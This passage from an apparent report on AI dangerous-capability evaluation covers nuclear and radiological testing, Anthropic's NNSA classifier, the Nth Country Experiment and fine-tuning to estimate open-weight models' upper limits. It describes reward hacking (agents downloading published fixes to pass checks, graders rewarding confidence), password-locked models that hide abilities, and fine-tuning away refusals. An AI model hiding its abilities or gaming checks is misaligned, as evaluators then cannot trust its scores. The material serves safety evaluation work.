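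For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to repeat the computer-based tests after fine-tuning the model on harmless chemistry. No trial of this kind should cover spreading an agent, and the developer should list that step as untested. A developer that has run only WMDP would do better to report that it hasn't properly assessed chemical weapons than to treat the biology results as covering both.

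## Testing nuclear and radiological ability without classified material

A private evaluator can't reliably grade a model's plan for a nuclear weapon the way a chemist can grade its plan for making a painkiller. The people who know the right answers work under secrecy rules and can't put them in a public test, and most people who write public tests don't know the answers. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, most information about nuclear weapon design is secret as soon as someone produces it, even if they used only public sources. An evaluator who got a very good answer from a model might therefore have no legal way to share it.

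### Nuclear weapons and radiological devices

Fissile material is the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, but not the only requirement. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an "incomplete list" of what a country needs, including processing plants, physicists, chemists, electronics specialists, money, a test site and institutions able to run a huge construction project. A model could do some of the specialists' work but hardly anything else on the list.

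The most plausible danger is therefore that AI helps a government that already has the rest. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could pass specialised knowledge to such states and might make secret programmes harder to detect. An uplift trial that used novices, as biology trials usually do, would miss this danger. The closest stand-ins for a hostile state's engineers are scientists with security clearances at national laboratories, whom a private company can't simply recruit.

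A radiological device needs neither fissile material nor a secret design, so a written test can cover more of the planning than it can for a nuclear weapon, and experts in radiation safety can mark much of the test without a clearance. Details of how hospitals and companies guard radioactive sources may still be restricted. The Nemesys study of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite found uplift only in the radiological domain, which is a good reason to assess nuclear and radiological threats separately.

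### Question sets built from public knowledge

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives the fullest public account of a developer's own tests of nuclear ability. OpenAI used no classified US information and acknowledges that this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development. It says a comprehensive evaluation would require the involvement of the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

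Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote both of OpenAI's multiple-choice tests. One has 222 nuclear engineering questions that emphasize topics relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 scored 70 percent on it.

That score is hard to interpret. With 87 questions, chance could move it by about 10 points in either direction. OpenAI gives no expert baseline, although it reports expert scores for several biology tests in the same document. Most of the topics concern radioactive sources or sabotage, and only two concern making a nuclear weapon. If the questions were spread evenly across the topics, a model could score 70 percent while getting every question about making a nuclear weapon wrong.

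OpenAI also had nine specialists question a version of o1 without safety training. The final risk ratings were Low for 32 of the 42 conversations and Medium for the other 10. Four of the conversations were first rated High, but other experts lowered those ratings. OpenAI sought further opinions only on ratings of High or above, so the review could not correct a Low or Medium rating that understated the risk.

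The released version refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of Low. That rating reflects the model's refusals rather than an inability to help, because the version without safety training had given help rated Medium in about a quarter of the conversations. For an open-weight model, the Medium ratings would be the relevant ones.

OpenAI concluded that the released o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons, but added that "this assessment is limited by what we can test". A commentary, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argues that the card's results did not come from the model OpenAI released, and that o1's scores on many of the danger tests were too low to be credible. Failing to draw out the model's full ability would weaken the nuclear result even if the questions were perfect.

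Later summaries give less detail about nuclear risk. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, gives a single rating of Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk together. The o1 card had rated chemical and biological risk Medium and nuclear risk Low, so a combined Medium doesn't show a model's level of nuclear risk. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy and made nuclear and radiological risk a subject for research, without the thresholds that apply to biology and cyber. The summary of ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers cyber, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. It has no nuclear rating, which doesn't mean that the nuclear risk is low.

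### Testing by the government

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons, has staff who can grade models' answers. It began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment.

Anthropic has published no results from that work. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic may therefore know whether its model did well without knowing which answers were right.

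The public learned much more about one safeguard from the partnership, a *classifier* that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the NNSA drew up and could legally share. Anthropic couldn't hand over users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on artificial ones based on examples from the NNSA, and the agency checked the labels.

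The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gives a figure of 96 percent, which is the share of all prompts that the classifier labeled correctly. That share depends on the proportion of test prompts that were concerning, which the published percentages imply was about 73 percent. If only 10 percent had been concerning, the same classifier would have labeled 99.5 percent of the prompts correctly.

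FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports more than 300 test prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. The classifier flagged none of those 80, but its true error rate on harmless prompts could still be almost 4 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would matter in practice, because hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot about nuclear weapons is trying to build one. At that rate, if there were 100,000 harmless conversations and 10 concerning ones, the classifier would flag about 1,000 of the harmless ones and 9 or 10 of the concerning ones.

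When Anthropic tried the classifier on real traffic, it did wrongly flag some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, although the red-teamers wrote deliberately concerning prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

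None of these figures measure what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The classifier can support only a control argument.

### Judging a result when the test is secret

Outsiders can't inspect the questions in a secret test, but they can ask how it was run. To interpret the results, they need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether its safeguards were off, how long the evaluators had, and whether anyone set the pass mark in advance. They also need separate results for nuclear and radiological threats. Developers could publish all of this without revealing how to make a weapon. If they say only that the government tested their model, readers have almost no reason to change their view of its risk.

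The NNSA's independence as an examiner also matters. It doesn't profit from sales of Claude, and its staff are better qualified than any private evaluator. But Axios reports that the partnership also aimed to find ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings, which makes the government a possible customer. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* describes the classifier as a past project within a wider collaboration with the Department of Energy. These ties don't show bias, but a statement signed by the NNSA would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's summary of the agency's views.

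Reassuring results will also probably reach outsiders more easily than alarming ones. If the agency announced that a model had solved a particular weapons problem, hostile governments could learn which model to use and what to ask. The agency would have a good reason to stay silent, so its silence is not evidence that a model did badly.

CSIS recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of their tests and that Congress fund access for independent evaluators. Reviewers with clearances could read the questions and the marking, then publish a short judgment of whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. The public would still have to take the result on trust, but it would have the reviewers' word as well as that of the company and its government partner.

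### The Nth Country Experiment

The closest thing to a nuclear uplift study took place in the 1960s and did not involve AI. US officials were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new PhDs, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

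None of the three had worked on weapons, and they lacked training in several relevant branches of physics. They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) write in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that almost half of that time went into the final report and other documents.

The laboratory took care to keep the physicists from learning its secrets. It isolated them from their colleagues and required them to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, in case someone's expression gave something away. Support staff did calculations for them using only public knowledge, and were told never to volunteer information. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's reports on the project, compared the staff to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the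 tourist is driving the wrong way.

A chatbot would usually point out the mistake, so a modern trial would give participants the kind of help that Livermore deliberately withheld. Some of a model's uplift might come from that help.

Weapons experts judged the final design a success. Dobson recalls Frank telling him the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to an account by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes government records. The estimated explosion was of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

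As an uplift study, the experiment has only one team, which worked without AI, and no team with AI to compare it with. Its main lesson for evaluators is that people without AI can already do very well. If able physicists can finish a paper design from library books, a model can't do much to raise their chance of finishing, though it could save them time. It might help weaker physicists much more. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, and said that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs.

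Livermore's experiment also excluded fissile material production, engineering and manufacturing, which account for most of the difficulty of getting nuclear weapons. The project's own report estimated that a plutonium production complex would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a sceptical post on a nuclear secrecy blog, stresses that the physicists did not build a bomb in any sense. It also offers a hunch that people with so little experience could not have been confident of their design.

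Two of Livermore's own experts, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique of the design, but the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redactions make their objections unclear. Officials have also withheld the list of sources the physicists used. As with the NNSA's tests of Claude, the public can't check the assessment. But the public does know who took part, what help they had, what the project left out and who judged the result, which is more than anyone has published about Claude's nuclear tests.

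### The case that design needs more than documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to reinvent much of that knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse.

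MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists badly underestimated the job. They write in The Independent that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had expected to be difficult.

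The book version of the article, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, also draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories. They said a new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and given up.

Other countries' programmes are the third source of evidence. A spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of an American bomb, but they still took four years to make their own, slightly longer than the American project had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and needed several years to master part of it. An American official remarked that having instructions does not guarantee success on the first try.

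MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. These countries also had to produce fissile material, so the delays don't show how long design alone would take. Some designers had an interest in stressing judgment and experience, because these were arguments for continuing nuclear tests. Most had also worked on sophisticated weapons with little room for error, and a crude weapon might need less skill.

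Much of the apparent conflict with the Livermore experiment disappears once the questions are separated.

| Question | Nth Country Experiment | MacKenzie and Spinardi |
|---|---|---|
| Can able newcomers draft a plausible design from public sources? | Yes, in the laboratory's judgment | They report similar cases |
| Is it easy to turn a design into a weapon? | Not tested | No |
| Can newcomers trust their design without a full test? | Dobson and Selden thought so | Doubtful, but they can't rule it out for a crude weapon |

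The main disagreement is over the last question, and neither side has decisive evidence. Nobody built the Livermore design. The experts who approved it had the experience that the young physicists lacked, so their approval doesn't show that a country without such experts could have known the design was sound. Frank thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

The disagreement about tacit knowledge affects how worrying a high score on a written nuclear test should be. A model trained on public text can't have read the judgment that weapon designers never wrote down, even in classified documents. But if a crude weapon needs little of that judgment, a model with excellent public knowledge could be dangerous in the hands of anyone who already had fissile material. Anyone claiming that a model can't help build a nuclear weapon because it lacks tacit knowledge therefore needs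 evidence about crude weapons as well as advanced ones, and a private developer has no way to collect it.

### What replaced full nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons scientists also have to rely on substitutes for a full test. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then, its laboratories have judged whether existing weapons would still work by running computer simulations, inspecting ageing weapons, and doing experiments that reproduce part of what happens in a weapon without a nuclear explosion. This programme is called *stockpile stewardship*.

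Like AI evaluators, the laboratories can't run the test they care about, so they infer its result from tests they can run. But the laboratories can check their methods against data from more than a thousand past American nuclear explosions. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they did not use a new computer program until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. AI evaluators can't check a question set this way because they have no record of models that did or didn't help someone build a nuclear weapon.

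Even with all those data, simulations could mislead. Designers considered a prediction good if it came within 25 percent of the measured force of the explosion. Some programs gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood, and two models could fit the same past tests but give different predictions for a new case. One veteran recalled that during an earlier pause in testing, which began in 1958, people started to believe their calculations, especially the younger people after experienced colleagues had left. AI evaluators could easily become overconfident in the same way about a question set that has ranked several generations of AI models sensibly.

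The NNSA could give them a partial substitute for past tests by running a series of models through both its secret test and a public question set, then publishing only how well the public scores predicted the secret ones. The models would need to be similar in general ability. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so the two tests might rank old and new models in the same order even if the public one measured nothing specific to weapons.

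A good match would let outsiders use the public test with more confidence, including on open-weight models that the agency had never seen. The comparison would need repeating as models improved, for the same reason that weapons scientists trust a simulation less when a weapon has changed a lot since its last full test. The secret test would still be a proxy, because its graders judge what a model writes and nobody builds anything from the answers.

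## Fine-tuning a model on harmless material to find its upper limit

A test of a finished model, even a secret test run by the NNSA, measures only what that model can do now. Developers estimate how far outsiders could improve an open-weight model by fine-tuning a copy on harmless material and testing it again.

Suitable material is harder to find for training than for testing because it has to contain the skill the model lacks. The most powerful kind of training also needs a score for every attempt.

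### What the training needs

Developers mainly use two kinds of fine-tuning. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked examples, which a person or a better model has to produce. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks many times, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, so the model can become better than any available teacher.

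Reinforcement learning works only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. A common method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all get the same score. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2 percent of tasks will produce even one success. If it succeeds half the time, nearly every task will produce both successes and failures. A cyber range that no model has ever finished can therefore be useless for training, even if it is a good test, unless it gives credit for partial progress.

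### Where the score comes from

CTF challenges can be scored automatically by checking whether the model captured the flag. Other break-ins are nearly as easy to score. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a model to gain full control of practice Linux machines, with a main score of 1 for success and −1 for failure. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) offers hundreds of verified challenges built for training. The paper also reports four bugs in the collection it started from, so even ready-made challenges need checking.

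Training on flaws in real software requires a more careful check. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained its MiMo models to reproduce known flaws from a public source of tens of thousands of confirmed cases. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that the check on whether a model has reproduced a flaw must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap" because it also serves as the training score. CyberGym's check accepts an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both and gets no credit. AI judges were also unreliable because they gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi instead used software to compare each crash with the record of the original flaw.

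Training can reward cheating even when the check on answers is accurate. In Xiaomi's ordinary programming tasks, some agents passed by downloading the published fix instead of working one out. Xiaomi used another agent to search for such shortcuts before training, and kept confirmed cases below 2 percent of attempts. An evaluator who missed the problem could train a model to look up answers and mistake the higher score for skill.

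An expert or a model usually has to grade biology answers, and experts are far too slow for training. Each step of Xiaomi's training used about 25,000 attempts. At five minutes each, an expert would need about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to grade one step. Multiple-choice questions don't need an expert or a model to grade them, but they cover little of what a scientist does.

A model can grade open-ended answers quickly, but its mistakes then become part of the training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as a sum:

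score = true quality + bias + random error

Suppose a grader gives five extra points to any answer that sounds confident. In a one-off test, this slightly favours models that already sound confident. Training against this grader rewards the model for sounding confident, so its score can rise by five points without any improvement in the biology in its answers. To detect this, experts can mark a sample of answers from before and after training without knowing which are which.

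Tests have a similar gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that success on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones rises fairly regularly with model capability, but that no single biology test serves the same purpose.

Chemists can measure a product's purity only after somebody has made it, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times. Chemistry training therefore also relies mostly on written questions. There is no usable public score for nuclear weapons work. A developer could train a model on public questions about reactor physics and raise its score without learning whether the model had become more useful to a weapons programme.

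### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable the model could be made in cyber and biology. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, excellent training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model further to remove its refusals, then tried to make one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in cyber.

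| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 264 CTF challenges | Public and in-house question sets, web-browsing tasks, protocols with errors that another model had inserted |
| Refusals before training | None on the tests | Many, mostly on one test about attacks |
| Result of training | Small gain on professional CTF challenges, within the margin of error; 0% on ranges without hints | Clear gains on several tests |
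| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Lower on every test | One point higher on one in-house test, lower on the others |
| Compared with people | No human baseline | Above experts on long answers about attacks, below them at finding faults in protocols |

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on CTF challenges that were at high school or college level, or had no assigned level. They kept the professional ones for the final test and used Cybench to decide when to stop training. They also tried training the model on a stronger model's solutions, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

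The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of open-source code might make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention. The estimate is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so it could be far off.

The 0 percent success rate on cyber ranges is also less conclusive than it looks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says evaluators ran each test 30 times. For any one range, 30 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried twelve times would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The model card also says no model solved a range even with hints, whereas the paper reports some success with hints. This may be because the two documents cover slightly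 different versions of gpt-oss.

In biology, OpenAI had to create much of its scored material. It had o3 insert errors into existing laboratory protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. OpenAI knew the right answers because o3 had inserted the errors. But the errors a model inserts may differ from the mistakes people make in the lab.

Part of the biology gain came from the model no longer refusing. To separate this from the effect of biology training, OpenAI also tested a copy that had lost its refusals but received no such training. The copy with biology training still scored below the expert baselines on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model tested scored below the experts' most common answers (80 percent) but above a scientist at the 80th percentile (63 percent).

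OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's High level for biological and chemical risk. The training material included chemistry questions, but all the published tests were about biology, so the model's upper limit in chemistry remains unknown. OpenAI did not train a copy of the model for nuclear work.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to what people could already download. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. In a later conference version of the paper, they conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

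### Why cyber training gained less

CTF challenges resemble real hacking more closely than written questions resemble laboratory work, yet training on them achieved less, mainly because the two copies of the model started with different weaknesses.

The original gpt-oss never refused a task on the cyber tests, so removing its refusals didn't help. Web access hardly helped either. The cyber copy didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and found something useful online in only 4 percent. Most of its failures came from poor general skills as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, used tools incorrectly and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills, and another 264 puzzles did little to improve them.

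The model improved more in biology, largely because it could now give answers it had been withholding and look up what it didn't know. It still fell short of experts at finding faults in protocols, a harder skill that the material had to teach. The larger gain is therefore not evidence that the biology material was a better proxy.

If a score barely changes after training, the model may be near its limit, or the training material may have lacked what the model needed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. Their cyber material had no real zero-days, they used fairly simple tools, and their collections were small. They also say that restoring hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training might make the model more capable.

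OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini. This milder form of filtering seems to have had little effect, since the two models did about equally well in biology once neither refused. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone restored the most hazardous documents.

### METR's review

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) examined OpenAI's method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of those, but METR's table adds up to 8.

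METR's most useful request was for training data closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA score could determine whether gpt-oss counted as dangerous. A model might fail that test merely because it had little practice at finding errors in protocols. In response, OpenAI added the protocols with o3's errors to the training data. gpt-oss still scored below the experts, which was better evidence of a real limit than a low score without that practice would have been.

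When measuring a model's current ability, evaluators try to keep its training well away from the test. To find its upper limit, they should train it on tasks as close to the test as possible, without using the test's own questions or answers. Any points the model gains from getting used to the format make a claim that it lacks the ability more conservative.

Another reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA from OpenAI's criteria because the test doesn't perfectly match real laboratory work. OpenAI rejected the proposal, saying that no other test measured the same skill and that removing it would leave a major gap.

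METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far below the dangerous level gpt-oss scored.

The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft, but METR says the removal did not affect its conclusions.

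### How the cyber result has aged

OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber, a level above High, and the model finished every completed run on Zero Energy. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model OpenAI had evaluated was still meaningfully below High.

Cheaper models have improved too. Xiaomi reports these scores for its older Pro model and its two newer models, of which Flash is the less capable.

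| Test | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing a known flaw) | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting a flaw, with partial credit) | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym (a complete exploit) | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

The jump from 40 to 94 percent on CyberGym doesn't show the effect of cyber training alone, because Xiaomi changed a great deal between versions and corrected faulty tasks in the test. Cyber also made up only 4 percent of the tasks in its reinforcement learning. Comparing Flash with Pro is more informative for anyone choosing a proxy, because a reviewer who saw only their CyberGym scores would conclude that they were equally capable. They score about the same on CyberGym, which tests the skill that Xiaomi trained directly, but Pro does almost twice as well on ExploitBench and three times as well on ExploitGym.

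The estimate for gpt-oss may also be out of date, because people can still download the 2025 weights and train them with newer methods, better material and help from stronger models. OpenAI's result shows roughly what a capable team could get gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025. A developer who cites it today would need to repeat the work.

### Cheap gains for cyber agents

An attacker may need far less than a million dollars to improve a model if its developer has not tried hard to raise its performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open coding model that solved 58 percent of a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. They used one high-end processor for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36, and improved the model's success rate by more than 40 percent, which would bring it above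 81 percent.

The largest gain came from having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. Giving it more attempts, or more turns within an attempt, also helped a lot. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the 58 percent is for single attempts, while some of the improved scores count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The test also had only 36 challenges.

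Wei and colleagues also improved the model's performance on challenges it had not seen by fine-tuning it on just 33 of its own successful runs. When they trained it for twice as long, its solutions became less varied, which made repeated attempts less useful.

These gains don't apply equally to every target, because a live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. Wei and colleagues want evaluators to assess such targets separately from those that allow unlimited attempts.

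The results are compatible with OpenAI's, because Wallace and colleagues started with a model that had already had extensive training as an agent, and their main CTF score allowed twelve attempts. Easy improvements are most likely where the original developer did little elicitation, so a low score from such a developer is especially suspect.

### Abilities that are hidden and abilities that are missing

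Nobody knows an ordinary model's true upper limit, so nobody can check whether fine-tuning has reached it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by creating models with a known limit. They trained the models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

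A few good demonstrations were often enough to fully recover an ability that the researchers had locked with a password. Fine-tuning on one skill could also bring back others, even some locked with a different password. This is encouraging for evaluators who can train only on harmless tasks, since that training might also bring out a hidden dangerous ability. But Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable where good demonstrations aren't available, for instance when the model is better than any human who could provide them. This was a minor worry in 2024, but it now applies to the strongest models in much of cybersecurity.

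O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied abilities that a model never had. They trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They then fine-tuned the models on more than 24,000 scientific documents of the kind they had removed, as a harmless proxy for truly dangerous material.

The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of this training, on roughly 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Together with the result from the password-locked models, this suggests that the speed of improvement can help show whether a model already had an ability. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably did, while a slow rise suggests that it is learning something new.

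Even after filtering, a model could still answer questions when given a passage that contained the answer, and no safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. An evaluator who tests a fine-tuned model without a search tool may therefore badly underestimate its abilities.

The experiment used small models, and its multiple-choice questions were easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

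They also point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to do that could train for longer. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a hazardous collection would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody knows how much more a model would learn from such a collection than from the harmless substitute, so the result can't give a firm upper limit for an attacker who has better material.

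*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning open models on harmless chemistry text raised their scores on hazardous chemistry tasks.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for three scores on each test: one for the released model, one for a copy without refusals, and one for a copy that has also been trained in the domain. If the developer gives only the first and last, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from new ability rather than from removing refusals. The developer should also show how the score changed during training, because if it was still rising at the end, the developer hasn't found the limit.

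When the score stays flat, the reviewer needs evidence that the material could teach the skill at all. One test is to train a weaker or less thoroughly trained model on the same material. If that model improves on new tasks of the same kind, the material probably teaches something, and the original model's failure to improve is more convincing. If neither model improves, the problem may be the material.

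Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open-weight release. They ask developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. Newer fine-tuning methods should be another reason to retest, even if the model hasn't changed.

The remaining checks depend on the domain.

- **Cyber:** The reviewer should ask whether the training included recent flaws in real software, and which tests the developer held back. At least one test should require more than the trained skill, such as a complete exploit if the training only covered crashes. If a range score is zero, the developer should report how many steps the model completed and how many attempts it had. Somebody should also have read the successful attempts for signs of cheating.
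- **Biology:** The reviewer needs to know who or what graded the answers during training, and whether experts marked a sample independently. The material should include failed experiments that real scientists have recorded, and not only invented errors. The final tests should allow web access, with the answers blocked.
- **Chemistry:** The developer should train and test a copy on chemistry specifically, because a model that gained little from biology training could still gain a lot from harmless chemistry.
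- **Nuclear and radiological:** No private developer can find the upper limit for nuclear weapons work with public material. The reviewer should ask whether a government laboratory tested a fine-tuned copy or only the released model. If it tested neither, the developer should say that the limit is unknown. The developer should report any results for radiological devices separately.
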